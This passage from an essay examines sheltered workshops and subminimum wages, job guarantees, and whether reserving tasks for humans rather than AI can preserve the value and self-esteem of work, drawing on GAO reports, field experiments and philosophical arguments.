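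In a 2025 report, also titled *Subminimum Wage Program*, GAO followed individual workers in Colorado and Oregon after those states moved away from certificates. Fewer than half of the people the states could track had moved to any other kind of employment. The other 54% to 61% were not working and attended services such as day programmes that teach social and living skills. The states could not easily trace people who had left Medicaid, who may have found jobs, retired or died, and no one knows how many people would have stopped working anyway. This is still the most direct evidence of what happened to the workers, and it is much less encouraging than the statewide averages.

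Oregon shows that both accounts can be true. The Oregon Department of Human Services notes in *Oregon's Employment First Outcomes Report* (2025) that the state's workshops had closed by 2020. By March 2024, the department counted 1,948 people working in community jobs with a coach's help, almost 24% more than four years earlier, but many former workshop workers were not among them.

### The case for keeping workshops

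Someone who ends up with no job may have been better off in the workshop before it closed. For *Some States Are Eliminating Subminimum Wages for People with Disabilities*, GAO interviewed nineteen former workers from the two states and their caregivers. More of them recalled good experiences than difficult ones, both in workshops and in ordinary jobs, and they often mentioned liking the tasks and the people. One former worker said they had liked working with their hands in woodwork. Work of this kind offers the company, routine and skill that the unemployed of Marienthal lost, and a day centre may not provide all three.

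Parents also value safety. Mike Montgomery, who used to run a workshop, recalls that doctors had told families their children needed a sheltered place, and that the idea of leaving it frightened them. One father who had wanted his son to stay later told Montgomery how happy the son was working in a restaurant. The story is usually, and fairly, used as an argument against workshops, but the parents' fear was reasonable because a restaurant can close or change its manager, and the father would then have to start again.

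Hugo Dwyer, who directs VOR, a group that supports keeping the workshops available, argues that they suit people who are capable of more than day programmes involve but whose difficulties would be too much for even a patient employer. He says nobody has to work in one. The UN committee doubts that the choice is free when ordinary employers turn disabled people away, and it adds that consent alone cannot rule out exploitation. People may also come to prefer the only option they have ever been offered. But some workers have made an informed choice to defend their workplaces. In 2012, workers at Remploy, a state-owned British company set up to employ disabled people, went on strike to stop the government from closing its factories. They had a union and ordinary wages, which suggests that people fight to keep decent jobs among colleagues, and that such jobs need not be low-paid.

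Disabled people disagree about sheltered work. In Maine, members of a self-advocacy group called Speaking Up for Us debated it for two years, and many worried about losing their jobs. They eventually denounced it publicly because they decided that earning $2 for a week's work was worse than losing a few jobs.

### Where the law stands

The number of Americans working under section 14(c) certificates fell from about 424,000 in 2001 to about 40,600 in 2024. In December 2024 the Department of Labor proposed to phase out the certificates by issuing no new ones and letting existing ones run for up to three more years. It received more than 17,000 comments. In July 2025, under a new administration, it withdrew the proposal and explained why in *Employment of Workers With Disabilities Under Section 14(c)* (2025).

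The main reason was that the department concluded only Congress could end the programme, because the 1938 Act says the department "shall" provide for certificates as far as necessary to prevent people from losing job opportunities. The department also argued that the tens of thousands of workers still in the programme indicated a continuing need for it. That inference is weak, because workers would also remain if they could not leave. Members of Congress who wanted the phase-out protested in a September 2025 letter that people with disabilities were being denied equal opportunity (Office of Senator Fetterman, 2025).

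Congress, by contrast, has since considered making it easier for young adults to enter subminimum wage jobs, and a House committee advanced a bill to do this in May 2026. Under a 2014 law, people aged 24 or younger must receive career counselling and try other services before an employer can pay them a subminimum wage. In July, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would drop the counselling requirements (Walsh 2026, *Cotton bill would drop pre-employment requirements for young adults entering subminimum wage jobs*). A provider in Texarkana welcomed Cotton's bill.

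The states are going in the opposite direction. Seventeen have passed laws against the certificates since 2015. Some took effect immediately, but others have long delays, and Virginia's ban will not be complete until 2030. Disability law offers another way to challenge the workshops. The federal Department of Justice's *United States' Investigation of Employment and Vocational Services* (2012) examined whether Oregon was violating the Americans with Disabilities Act by placing people in segregated workshops unnecessarily. A lawsuit over the workshops, *Lane v. Brown*, ended in a settlement that the state completed in 2022.

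In 2023, Australia's royal commission on the treatment of disabled people recommended a middle course in which the government would top up the lowest wages to at least half of the national minimum, with a path to the full minimum by 2034. This would raise pay without waiting for agreement on what to do about segregation.

### Which objections apply to tasks reserved from AI

The UN committee says that employers should not restrict disabled people to "reserved jobs". Under a 1944 law, the British government reserved two occupations for disabled people, lift attendant and car park attendant. This helped disabled people get hired by keeping other applicants out, but the choice of jobs also showed what sort of work the state thought they were fit for.

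Reserving a task for humans restricts AI, but it need not confine anyone to that task. A resident who captions photographs for the town may be free to do any other work she can find. Whether the objections to sheltered workshops apply to her depends largely on what other work is available.

One objection to sheltered workshops is that they segregate their workers, and jobs reserved for humans could do the same. If some people design bridges with the help of AI while others caption photographs in a building across town because no one else will hire them, the captioners are in much the same position as workshop workers. The resemblance grows as more of the reserved jobs go to one recognisable group, such as people over fifty or people without degrees. But if machines can do everything as well and as cheaply as people, every remaining job is reserved, so there is no open workplace to be shut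 out of. Some reserved jobs might still be more prestigious than others, and giving those to a favoured few would be unfair, but that is a complaint about how people share out the jobs.

The objection to low pay also applies to tasks reserved for humans, because the piece-rate formula could use a machine's output as its standard. If an hour of computing costs $8.00 and produces 8,000 captions, a council that set its rate by the machine instead of by three experienced workers would pay a tenth of a cent per caption. A resident who wrote twenty in an hour would earn two cents. To pay her a living wage, the council would have to stop tying her pay to the machine's output, and somebody would have to cover the difference. Remploy shows that a protected workplace can pay ordinary wages, but also that a government covering the difference can decide to stop.

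Being able to leave a reserved post matters most if automation is partial. A 40-year-old translator who takes one may be comfortable for ten years while her former colleagues learn work that clients still want. If the post then disappears, she will be like the woman in North Dakota, with a decade of experience that counts for little elsewhere. Under full automation there would be no ordinary jobs to move to, so people would instead need to be able to do something like change roles or stop working without losing their income. Benefits rules can easily restrict such choices, as they do for American workshop workers who limit their hours to keep their Medicaid.

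Reserving tasks can also lead to low expectations, though in a different way from sheltered workshops. Workshop managers had to believe that their workers could not cope elsewhere, whereas a council that reserves a task only has to believe that the software is good at it, which implies nothing bad about the residents. But the council may come to share the managers' belief and conclude that people who need reserved work can do nothing else. If the residents then work without AI while everyone else learns to use it, they will fall behind, and their slowness will seem to confirm that conclusion. The council could guard against this by giving the residents regular chances to try other work with good tools.

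Barry's rocks are a poor guide to reserved tasks in general, because people can want what a reserved task produces. A town may want captions no matter who writes them, just as the hearing-aid company wanted its boxes. But whoever reserves tasks and promises people work may run out of tasks that someone wants done and start inventing pointless ones, as sheltered workshops do between contracts.

Managers of reserved jobs would have almost the same interests as managers of sheltered workshops. An agency that received public money for each person in a reserved role would have a reason to keep people there, report that they were happy, and exaggerate how badly they would fare without the role. The Evansville workshop's budget illustrates this risk and suggests that whoever runs reserved jobs should not also judge whether people still need them.

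### AI as a job coach

Critics of workshops asked for help in getting ordinary jobs, not for better workshops, and AI could supply some of that help. William, a 21-year-old with an intellectual disability, worked at a McDonald's in Minnesota and was once employee of the month. A job coach helped him with transport, instructions and safety. When the county cut the coach's time from three hours a day to three hours a week, William knew he could not manage, so he appealed and won. An AI system could do part of the coach's job throughout every shift, by talking him through each step, reading labels aloud or warning him that the fryer was hot.

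Help like this avoids most of the objections. William works among other people for an ordinary wage, making food that customers have ordered, and no manager's grant depends on keeping him. The worker might also own the tool. Laura, who has a mental illness and worked in a small bakery in Georgia, used an employment programme to buy an espresso machine that the shop could not afford. The bakery became a coffee shop, and Laura still owned the machine and could take it to another job.

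Support from software has a limit, though, that human job coaches rarely ran into. A coach could usually do the worker's job as well, but a coach's time is expensive and the aim is for the coach to withdraw, whereas software is cheap and can stay. This may not matter in a kitchen, because a program that can explain how to clean a fryer still can't clean one. It matters a great deal at a desk, where a system that can coach someone through writing a caption can usually write the caption itself. Unless the worker adds something the system lacks, such as a memory of who lived in the house in the picture, "helping" her means leaving her the last step when nobody needs her to take it. Calling this support would hide the fact that it is also a reserved task.

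Help from AI is comparable to supported employment only where a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone, or where people want the work done by a person. That covers a lot of work at present, and in those cases there is little reason to reserve tasks, since help gives people the same benefits with fewer of the workshop's faults. Reserving tasks is for people whom such help would leave without work, much as Dwyer defends workshops for people whom neither employers nor day programmes suit. What happened in Colorado and Oregon is a reason to find out who those people are before taking away what they have.

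## Job guarantees and the charge of make-work

A job guarantee is a public promise of paid work to anyone who can work and wants a job, so it must find tasks for everyone who applies, whereas a sheltered workshop needs them only for the people it has taken on. Critics suspect that a job guarantee would soon run out of useful tasks and give people pointless ones, like Barry's box of rocks. The dispute is also relevant to reserving tasks for humans rather than AI, partly because economists have tested created work on real workers.

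### How a job guarantee works

In 1943, two reports by President Franklin Roosevelt's planning board proposed a federal agency to employ everyone willing and able to work, according to *Jobs for All*, an essay that argues for a right to a job. In 1944 Roosevelt called for Americans to have "the right to a useful and remunerative job". A Full-Employment Bill followed in 1945, but the law that Congress passed in 1946 did not guarantee anyone a job.

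The economist Pavlina Tcherneva describes a modern job guarantee in her book *The Case for a Job Guarantee* (2020). The national government pays the wages, while councils and charities propose and run the projects. Anyone who wants a job can get one through a local employment office at a fixed living wage ($15 an hour in her American version). Suppose a cannery closes and lays off four hundred people. They can go to the employment office that week, so the scheme grows without the government having to decide to expand it. When the cannery reopens, it hires them back by offering a little more than the guaranteed wage, and the scheme shrinks. Economists call this pool of workers a buffer stock, after the stores of grain that governments built up when prices fell and sold off when prices rose.

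Supporters set demanding standards for guaranteed jobs. Harvey (2005), in *The Right to Work and Basic Income Guarantees*, identifies five parts of the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. People must be able to get a paying job, not just compete fairly for too few of them. The job must offer decent conditions and a wage that supports a dignified life. Workers must have a reasonable selection of jobs to choose from and be free to refuse them. They must get equal pay for equal work and be able to join a union. Several American workshops would meet none of these conditions. The declaration's drafters considered adding a duty to work but rejected it, so on Harvey's reading a government could guarantee everyone a job and still pay an income to people who turned it down.

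### Useful work that can wait

The scheme can grow and shrink only if its projects can start when the cannery shuts and stop when it reopens. This makes the work hard to choose, because it has to be useful enough to be worth doing but dispensable enough that nobody suffers when the workers leave for better pay. Visiting frail people at home is a typical suggestion. If the visits matter, it would be cruel to cancel them whenever business picks up, and the county should hire permanent staff. But it is hard to see why the county should pay for visits that nobody would miss. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank, says of the job guarantee that "its very design requires that the tasks be unnecessary".

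That goes a bit too far, because some useful work can wait. Repairing a footpath, planting trees or sorting an archive can be put off for another year and still be worth doing. The town's old photographs had gone without captions for decades and could have gone without them for a few more years. But the work also has to suit whoever happens to be unemployed, with little equipment and little time for training. Quartz's *The idea that everyone should have a job is so common* reports the political theorist Jon Elster's view that a state could only guarantee work that was fairly unskilled, labour-intensive and short. An archive may need someone who can read nineteenth-century handwriting, and the cannery may not have employed anyone who can.

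The philosopher Michael Howard points out in *Basic Income and Job Guarantees* (2005) that nobody in this dispute objects to public jobs that cover their own costs or supply something the public needs anyway. The disagreement is about people who are still looking for work after the government has created all of those jobs. Employing them will cost more than it brings in every year, and the money could have gone to schools, hospitals or a higher basic income. The economist Guy Standing opposes creating these additional jobs. In *Why Basic Income Is Needed for a Right to Work* (2005), he argues that a government should create a public job only because people need the service, and that public works are bound to be inefficient because efficiency is not their main purpose.

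Reserving tasks from AI changes this problem in two ways. First, if machines have displaced people for good, the workers won't leave for other jobs when the economy booms, so the tasks no longer have to be ones that can stop at short notice. A council could reserve work that people rely on every day. Second, the cost of reserving a task depends on the price of the machine that could do it. Suppose the captions are worth more to the town than the residents' wages. The town then gains by hiring the residents rather than leaving the photographs uncaptioned. If software would cost as much as the residents do, the town also loses nothing by hiring them instead of using it. But if the software becomes ten times cheaper, nine-tenths of the wage becomes a subsidy, even though the residents are doing the same work.

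### Whether to guarantee jobs or income

Most critics of the job guarantee would rather give people a basic income. Harvey thinks this is a false choice. A society has to decide what to do both for people who want a job and can't find one and for people who can't or won't take one. A basic income is a good answer to the second problem if the country can afford it, but it does not provide jobs. Wisman, in *The Moral Imperative and Social Rationality of Government-Guaranteed Employment and Reskilling*, would add retraining to the guarantee where appropriate, which might spare people the dead end that so many workshop employees reached.

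Standing objects that a job guarantee offers people labour rather than work. By work he means any creative or useful activity, including care for one's own family, and by labour he means doing what a boss says for pay. A young man in the slums of Kingston, Jamaica, told him, "I want a work, not a job." Standing took him to mean an occupation that would give him security and the respect of his neighbours. Digging roads in the heat for a modest wage would not have given him that, and it would have taken up time in which he might have found it.

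Harvey quotes Kildal's objection to guaranteeing a job that people may refuse. She argues that if those who refuse still get enough to live on, the right that matters is the right to an income, and if they don't, the state is forcing them to take the job. In *The Social Basis of Self-Respect* (1998), Kildal concludes that the benefits usually credited to paid work make a better case for a basic income than for a right to work. Harvey answers that refusing a job differs from being unable to get one, and that a person with a secure income may still want the job. His logic seems right, but Standing replies from history that governments that set out to provide jobs have tended to slide into talk of dependency and a duty to take the jobs.

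openDemocracy's *Why a Job Guarantee is a bad joke for the precariat* lists practical objections. A subsidised gardener may put an unsubsidised one out of business. Some of the money will pay for jobs that would have existed anyway. People who can't lose their jobs may not try very hard. The article also asks what happens when an employer wants to buy technology that would make a guaranteed job unnecessary. In 2018 that was one item in a long list, but for a reserved task it is the whole issue, since the technology is already there. A guarantee of *some* job would let the employer buy the machine and move the worker. A guarantee of *this* job would not.

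Howard thinks the deepest disagreement is over whether the state may favour people who want jobs. He imagines two people who receive the same basic income. Jane wants a job but can't find one, and Jim likes a simple life. Paying for Jane's job lowers the basic income for both of them, so Jim may have to take work he doesn't want. Supporters of the job guarantee must say that everyone ought to want a job, as they would say of healthcare. Howard denies this and sides with Jim. An article in The New Republic also argues for a basic income over a job guarantee, because a basic income includes children, disabled people and everyone else who cannot work.

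But Howard worries about where this could lead. He cites Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which a few people look after the machines while the rest live on an income and have nothing to do. "No one wants to live a superfluous life," he writes. He therefore thinks a just society might spend some of the basic income on creating a wider range of roles, paid and unpaid. That would allow some tasks to be reserved for people, but not a rule that everyone must have one.

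### Elster's objection

Elster raised a more awkward problem in a 1988 essay, *Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?* If people only needed money, the state could send it to them. Giving them a job instead must be justified by some further benefit, and supporters most often name self-esteem. People get self-esteem from work largely because others value what they do. But others have little reason to value work that the state hands out as an entitlement and that visibly costs more than it produces. The worker then has little reason to think that they value it, so the job undermines the self-esteem it was meant to provide.

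The objection fits a pattern Elster had described in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Some states of mind come about only as by-products of doing something else. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps a person awake, and trying to be spontaneous fails. Pride in one's work is plausibly a by-product of making something people want.

He doubted that a right to work could secure the other benefits of work either. People form friendships at work when their jobs are stable, but a state that shifts workers wherever it needs them can't keep teams together. People develop their talents in jobs that suit them, but no state can let everyone who wants to "direct epic color films" do so.

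A job guarantee might have several motives, but a government could still truthfully tell its workers that the county needs the footpath. Anyone who reserves tasks for humans can't give a similar answer. If the council explains its real reason for hiring the residents, it tells them that it didn't hire them for their captions.

One reason to keep quiet about the subsidy is that it might harm workers' self-respect. Howard reports that the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs thinks wage subsidies would do this if they conspicuously marked off the jobs of unskilled workers. Van Parijs also suggests that a guaranteed income could do harm by locking people into unemployment. Howard thinks both harms are avoidable. A government can avoid marking people off without lying, for instance by subsidising every low-paid job instead of opening a special centre for the unemployed. It seems harder for a council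 to obscure, without lying, the fact that a program could do the residents' work.

### Two replies from Kavka

In *Disability and the Right to Work*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1992) defends a right to work for disabled people against this kind of objection, and asks whether subsidised jobs would bring them respect. Desmond (2025) sets out Kavka's two replies in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*.

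Kavka's more modest reply is that a job received as an entitlement may give less self-esteem than one won on merit, but surely gives more than having no job. That depends on the job. The People's Policy Project cites an Australian study in which the mental health scores of unemployed people rose by an average of 3.3 points if they moved into a good job, fell by 1.0 if they stayed unemployed, and fell by 5.6 if they moved into a poor job. In a British study, people who moved from unemployment into poor-quality jobs had worse signs of long-term stress in their blood than those who remained unemployed. Neither study was randomized, though the British researchers thought it unlikely that earlier health differences explained their result. Kavka's reply holds for decent jobs, but not for a job like shredding paper all day.

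He also argues that how a person got a job affects what others think of them, but probably less than what they do once they are there. This matches ordinary experience. Colleagues may resent the owner's nephew on his first day, but if he turns out to be the one who can calm an angry customer, they will come to rely on him and forget how he got the job.

Still, the reply holds only if good performance earns esteem, and in many jobs it earns very little. The call-centre agent in Sogani's *Work, Social Status and Self-Esteem* (2025) is one example, even though nobody gave the agent the job as a favour. Sogani also explains that status depends on what people around the worker believe. A corner office raises its occupant's standing only in a firm where people prize corner offices. A reserved job might likewise carry a stigma in a town that thinks of it as charity, but not in a town where most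 people have one.

In a footnote, Kavka answers a related charge from Robert Goodin, who had argued that people permanently incapacitated by an injury would be "living a lie" if they carried on with their old plans. Kavka replies that whether a plan is realistic depends partly on the training, income and job opportunities that society provides, so society can't refuse to provide them on the grounds that the plan is unrealistic. A translator who hopes to keep translating after machines have caught up could say the same, because her plan is realistic if someone reserves translation work for people. This shows only that her plan could succeed, and leaves open whether others should bear the burden of reserving the work.

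### Arneson on jobs and cash

Arneson (1990), in *Is Work Special?*, gives a reason for guaranteeing jobs that does not depend on esteem. A cash payment would attract people he calls "nonneedy bohemians", who could earn a living but prefer not to, and whose lives are going well. A job would take up their time, so they would tend not to apply, and the help would go to people who are badly off.

That may be a good way to aim public money, but it is no defence against the charge of make-work. Moving rocks from box to box would keep the bohemians away at least as well as repairing a footpath. It also gives little reason to hold back a machine. If the captioning job existed only to find out who needed help, the council would be making people work forty hours a week to prove they needed it.

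Arneson also addresses an economic objection. Firms sometimes pay more than they have to so that workers will fear losing their jobs and make an effort. If every dismissed worker could get an equally good guaranteed job, dismissal would no longer be a threat. The objection is much weaker if the guaranteed job pays somewhat less than similar private ones, as it would in Tcherneva's design whenever firms offer higher pay to hire workers away.

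He rejects the claim that people who can't support themselves in the market *cannot* keep their self-respect or self-esteem. A few clear exceptions would refute it. The claim also treats the market wage as a measure of what someone deserves credit for. A new loom can halve a weaver's wage even though she weaves as well as ever. If she and her neighbours understand why her wage fell, they have no reason to think less of her.

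The example of the weaver only partly supports reserving tasks for humans. She can still be proud of her skill after the new loom arrives, but perhaps not of supplying the town with cloth, since the loom would supply it without her.

### Desmond's right to contribute

Desmond accepts that work serves people's interests in self-esteem, the development of their abilities and good relations with others, and asks whether those interests support a right to a job. Like Brownlee, Desmond bases rights on interests weighty enough to impose duties on others. Because those duties are a burden, Desmond says a right must be effective, meaning that carrying out the duty serves the interest, and efficient, meaning that no other right would do as much good with less burden.

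A right may be ineffective because recognising it spoils the thing it promises. Many people have a deep interest in being loved by a romantic partner. If they had a right to declarations of love, the partner would have a duty to make them, and declarations made out of duty would not satisfy that interest. Desmond thinks the same may be true of esteem for work. Once a job is a public entitlement, others may see it as a government handout rather than an achievement.

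Desmond mentions in a footnote that parental love is different. A mother has a duty to love her child, and the child benefits no less even if both of them know it. So a lot depends on whether esteem at work is more like romantic love or parental love. Part of the value of romantic love is being chosen over other people. Some jobs are like that, such as a seat in a famous orchestra. But passengers who are grateful to a bus driver care that the bus came, and rarely care whether she beat forty other applicants. An entitlement to a job like hers need not spoil the esteem that comes with it.

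A right to glacier water would meet everyone's need to drink, but it fails the efficiency test because a right to clean water from any source would meet that need more cheaply. Desmond asks which feature of a job produces the benefits other than income. People admire a nurse for what she does for her patients, not for being paid. She develops her abilities by using them and makes friends by working beside others. If pay plays no part in these benefits, a right to contribute without pay would provide them too, and a basic income could provide the money. Desmond concludes that these benefits give no reason to prefer a right to work over that combination. Kavka had come close to this view when he allowed that even unpaid work could satisfy a disabled person's right to work if it drew on their skills and they had enough to live on.

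Desmond's accounting seems mistaken, though. Desmond assumes at the start that a guaranteed job and a basic income provide an income equally well and at equal cost. Suppose each costs $20,000 a year. The job gives Jane an income and somewhere to contribute. The basic income gives her only the income, and finding her an organised place to volunteer, with tools, costs extra. On that assumption, the job is better value. Desmond counts the wage as an added cost of the job's other benefits, although it was already counted as the cost of providing the income. The argument can be repaired if jobs good enough to support friendship and talent cost much more than ordinary ones, and Desmond thinks they would.

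Pay also probably makes some difference to esteem. A wage is some evidence that the work is wanted, because someone gave up money for it. A volunteer's help is free, so an organiser may accept it just to be polite. In a guaranteed job the wage is weaker evidence, because taxpayers fund it and may do so out of kindness, whether or not they want the work done.

Desmond then defends the right to contribute itself, finding Brownlee's case for it incomplete. Desmond argues that people can't have self-esteem without doing things that others could appreciate, and that others appreciate what serves somebody's interests. But Desmond allows these to be the interests of the person acting. Someone who runs a fast hundred metres for her own satisfaction would then qualify, even though she has not contributed to anyone else. The argument therefore shows more clearly that people need to do things others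 could appreciate than that they need to be useful.

A government might try to save money by persuading people that worthless activities are valuable. Desmond thinks it will usually be fairly obvious whether an activity helps anyone. If the deception did succeed, Desmond adds, perhaps the right is only to contribute in ways that one's society considers valuable, since an activity can earn people esteem even if it has no real value. This would permit a great deal of make-work, as long as people believed the work was valuable.

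If Althorpe and Finneron-Burns are right about what automation would take away, a right to contribute would be hardest to honour in a world with very capable machines, whether or not the contribution is paid. Desmond leaves open how a society could create opportunities for people who lack them, a question for later research, and reserving tasks for humans would be one way to do it.

### Does an entitlement destroy esteem?

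Desmond admits that the claim about esteem is "somewhat conjectural", and limits it to societies that look down on handouts. Few countries have had job guarantees to study, so the evidence comes from research by the psychologist Madeline Heilman and her colleagues on preferential hiring. In a 1987 laboratory experiment, they assigned men and women to lead a two-person task, and told some that they had earned the role and others that they got it because of their sex. Women who believed they got the role because of their sex rated their own leadership lower, took less credit for success and were less keen to go on leading. Men who believed this were hardly affected. In 1992 they found that people judged a woman less competent when they thought she had been hired through affirmative action.

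These results show that the reason someone is selected can undermine their confidence. The men's reaction matters as much as the women's, because it suggests that an unearned role mainly harms people who already have cause to doubt how others see them. Preferential hiring also differs from a job guarantee because some applicants lose out, and observers can suppose that one of them was a better candidate. When everyone who wants a job gets one, nobody is passed over. Reserving a task for humans, however, passes over the machine, which by definition would have done the task at least as well.

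A more direct test took place in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal. From 2020, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for a year or more. People could decline without losing their benefits. Those who accepted prepared for some weeks, then took a subsidised job with an existing employer or joined a new social enterprise. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*. They sorted 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one of each pair to start in October 2020, while the other waited until February 2021. They compared the two groups just before the second one started. They also compared the municipality with a weighted average of similar towns, and its unemployed residents with unemployed people elsewhere.

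People already at work were better off financially and scored higher on well-being, including on Jahoda's latent functions. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the municipality fell sharply, with no sign that other residents lost jobs as a result. People still waiting for their jobs also reported greater well-being, higher status and a stronger sense of inclusion than similar people in other towns.

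This result counts against the conjecture. The entitlement was highly visible, in a place famous for unemployment and full of visiting journalists, yet people felt that their standing had risen, some of them before they had done any work. With 31 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, so the experiment can detect only large effects. It also measured how participants thought others saw them, not what their neighbours thought. Elster could still argue that the participants' pride rested on a mistake, but not that the guarantee had prevented them from feeling it.

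### Work or the same money

The Austrian scheme gave people both work and higher pay. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra tested the effects of work and money separately in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. The refugees had fled Myanmar and had very little chance of legal employment. The researchers randomly gave some of them a simple surveying job for about two months, recording what their neighbours were doing. Others received the same amount of money each week without working, and a control group received neither the job nor the money.

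The job raised psychological well-being by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the control group. The money alone made no clear difference, although each weekly payment was more than twice what the recipients had in savings when the study began. Most of the benefit of working went to the men. At the end, 66% of those with jobs were willing to give up a cash payment to work for nothing.

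The refugees were very poor, and most of them still preferred unpaid work to unearned money. This supports Desmond's view that the wage is not what makes work good for people, and it is evidence against the view that a cheque can replace a job. It doesn't show that the refugees valued contributing, because the work also gave them a reason to leave the shelter, a role that others could see, and something to think about besides what had happened to them. Almost nobody in the camp had a job, so having any job set a person apart. The result may not apply to people with a basic income in a rich town, who would have many more ways to fill their time.

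### When the worker can see that the work is pointless

The surveying job at least looked useful. In *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (2008), Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec tested how people respond when their work doesn't even look useful. They paid forty male students at Harvard to build small Lego figures, at $2.00 for the first, $1.89 for the second and 11 cents less for each one after that, and let them stop at any time. For half of the students, the experimenter lined up the finished figures on the desk. For the others, he took each figure apart while the student was building the next, and handed back the pieces. The students whose figures were kept built 10.6 on average, and those whose figures were taken apart built 7.2, though the task and the pay were the same.

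In a companion experiment, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched sheets of random letters for repeated pairs, again for pay that fell with each sheet. Some wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. These students completed about nine sheets on average. When the experimenter shredded the sheets without looking at them, students completed 6.3, even though they could have cheated without anyone knowing. When he put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, students completed 6.8, only slightly more.

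Both experiments confirm that obviously futile work discourages people. Yet nobody needed the Lego figures on the desk or planned to use the letter counts, and a glance at the sheets before filing them was enough to restore most of the motivation. Workers' contentment in a created job is therefore weak evidence that anyone wants what they make. The students also worked for only an hour or so, for pocket money. Someone who has counted letters for five years may start to wonder whether anyone uses the counts.

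### Looking for work that nobody else does

France has tried to create useful jobs on a larger scale. Its "zero long-term unemployment territories" began in ten areas after a 2016 law, and a 2020 law extended the experiment. Local non-profit companies offer long-term unemployed residents permanent contracts at the minimum wage, and the workers choose their own hours. To avoid the displacement that openDemocracy warns of, the companies are supposed to do only work that does not compete with local businesses, such as sorting recyclable waste, growing vegetables or running errands for old people.

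That rule brings back the dilemma, because if people want a service and can pay for it, a business probably supplies it already. The companies have to look for things that people want but not enough to pay the full price. Evaluators of the first ten areas found that the jobs improved workers' living conditions and confidence, but that some workers had too little to do. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the scheme in 2025 and put the cost at about €28,000 a year for each full-time job. The scheme's founders had hoped that savings on benefits would cover most of this cost, but the savings have been smaller than they expected.

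The French companies have one advantage that a reserver lacks, which is that the tasks they find would usually go undone otherwise. If the van doesn't come, the old man has no shopping. Much of the work in Gramatneusiedl would also have gone undone, and the refugees in Bangladesh had no reason to think that the researchers could get their records more easily. Even the Lego builders were not competing with anything. All of these people could believe that the result depended on them, or at least had no one beside them who could produce it faster.

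A resident captioning photographs would know about the software. To learn how much that matters, researchers could repeat the experiment in the camps with another group that had the same job and pay but knew that a few cameras could have kept the record just as well. If two-thirds of that group still chose to work for nothing, Elster's objection would look much weaker. If most of them took the money, it would suggest that the others had valued the work because they felt needed.

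## When a contribution is real

A resident may write captions that software could have written just as well. Whether she contributes anything by doing so depends on what she compares her work with, and three tests give different answers.

A person contributes under the production test if she produces something that serves other people's interests. The dependence test is stricter because it also requires that the result would not have existed without her. The improvement test requires that the recipients be better off than they would have been under the available alternative. A plumber who mends a family's boiler on Christmas Eve passes all three tests if he did the repair, no other plumber would have come, and the family's house would otherwise have been cold.

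If the recipients care only about the product, someone who does a reserved task can't pass the improvement test, because a reserved task is by definition one the machine could do at least as well. A resident's captions are as good as the machine's would be, so nobody in the town loses by getting them from a resident, but recipients do lose when the machine would have done the task better.

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women for breast cancer, and 60 of them have it. A machine would find 57 of the cancers. The hospital's radiologist finds 52, all of which the machine would have found, and she raises as many false alarms as it would. The machine would cost no more than she does. The hospital leaves it switched off because reading scans is the centre of her working life.

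She passes the production test, because she made the 52 diagnoses. She also passes the dependence test, because the hospital has nobody else to read the scans, so without her those 52 women would have gone undiagnosed. But none of the 52 is better off than if the machine had read her scan, and five other women go home with cancers that it would have caught.

The women she diagnosed have reason to thank her, but the five cancers she missed count heavily against the hospital's decision to leave the scans to her. She is not to blame for missing them, since she read the scans as well as she could and the hospital chose who would read them. Still, she may find it hard to be proud of her 52 diagnoses without thinking about the cancers she missed.

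### The case against keeping a job as a favour

Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, ask whether a society should hold AI back to protect the pride people take in their work. One way would be to stop developing AI altogether. They reject this as unrealistic while the United States and China are rivals. They also think it would sacrifice too much, because AI could relieve suffering and most people don't much like their jobs, citing a Gallup poll in which about 85% of people did not feel engaged at work. The other way is to keep developing AI but not use it where it would threaten people's identity as workers, which amounts to reserving those workers' tasks for them.

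Cordasco and Véliz describe four sources of self-esteem in work. A janitor is proud that his wage supports his family. Elena, the narrator of Elena Ferrante's novel *The Story of a New Name*, becomes a writer largely to impress her friend Lila, and her pride fades when Lila is unmoved. Sherlock Holmes loves hard problems that he is uniquely suited to solve. A doctor is proud of healing the sick. Cordasco and Véliz call the janitor's and Elena's pride extrinsic, because both could get what they want from many other jobs. Holmes's pride is intrinsic, because it comes from the work itself. The doctor's pride is a mixture, because it can come only from practicing medicine, but the patient's health is a goal outside the work that someone or something else might achieve.

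Reserving the work would do little for most of these people. If AI has made the country rich enough to pay everyone a basic income, the janitor's family no longer needs his wage, and keeping cleaning machines out of the building won't change that. Elena's profession loses its prestige once machines write better novels, whether or not publishers print them. Like Holmes, the radiologist can still enjoy using a skill that few people have, but like the doctor, she also wants fewer women to die, and she knows the machine would serve that aim better. Cordasco and Véliz suggest that a radiologist who cared enough about preventing those deaths might feel obliged to lobby for the machine that would put her out of work.

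An obvious objection is that the janitor is still cleaning the floors. One reply is that his relationship to the job has changed, because other people now keep it going as a "favor". He may feel that he is living in a simulation, and depending on other people's goodwill can humiliate him even if they mean well.

Someone could also object that people are good at believing flattering things about themselves. The radiologist might persuade herself that the machine's accuracy is exaggerated, or that patients would never trust it. Cordasco and Véliz answer with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like while they believe it is real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to live their actual lives. Cordasco and Véliz think the example works even better for self-esteem than for pleasure. Winning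 a simulated Grand Slam final might be thrilling, but someone who plugged in for that feeling has won nothing to be proud of. They also think self-esteem helps people hold themselves to standards, which it can't do if it doesn't reflect the truth.

Their argument can be put in four premises:

1. The pride that people take in their work rests largely on the belief that others need them to do it.
2. If a machine could do the work at least as well, and people keep it from the machine for the worker's sake, nobody needs the worker to do it.
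3. A worker who knows this will lose much of that pride.
4. A worker who doesn't know it has pride that rests on a mistake, and such pride isn't worth protecting.

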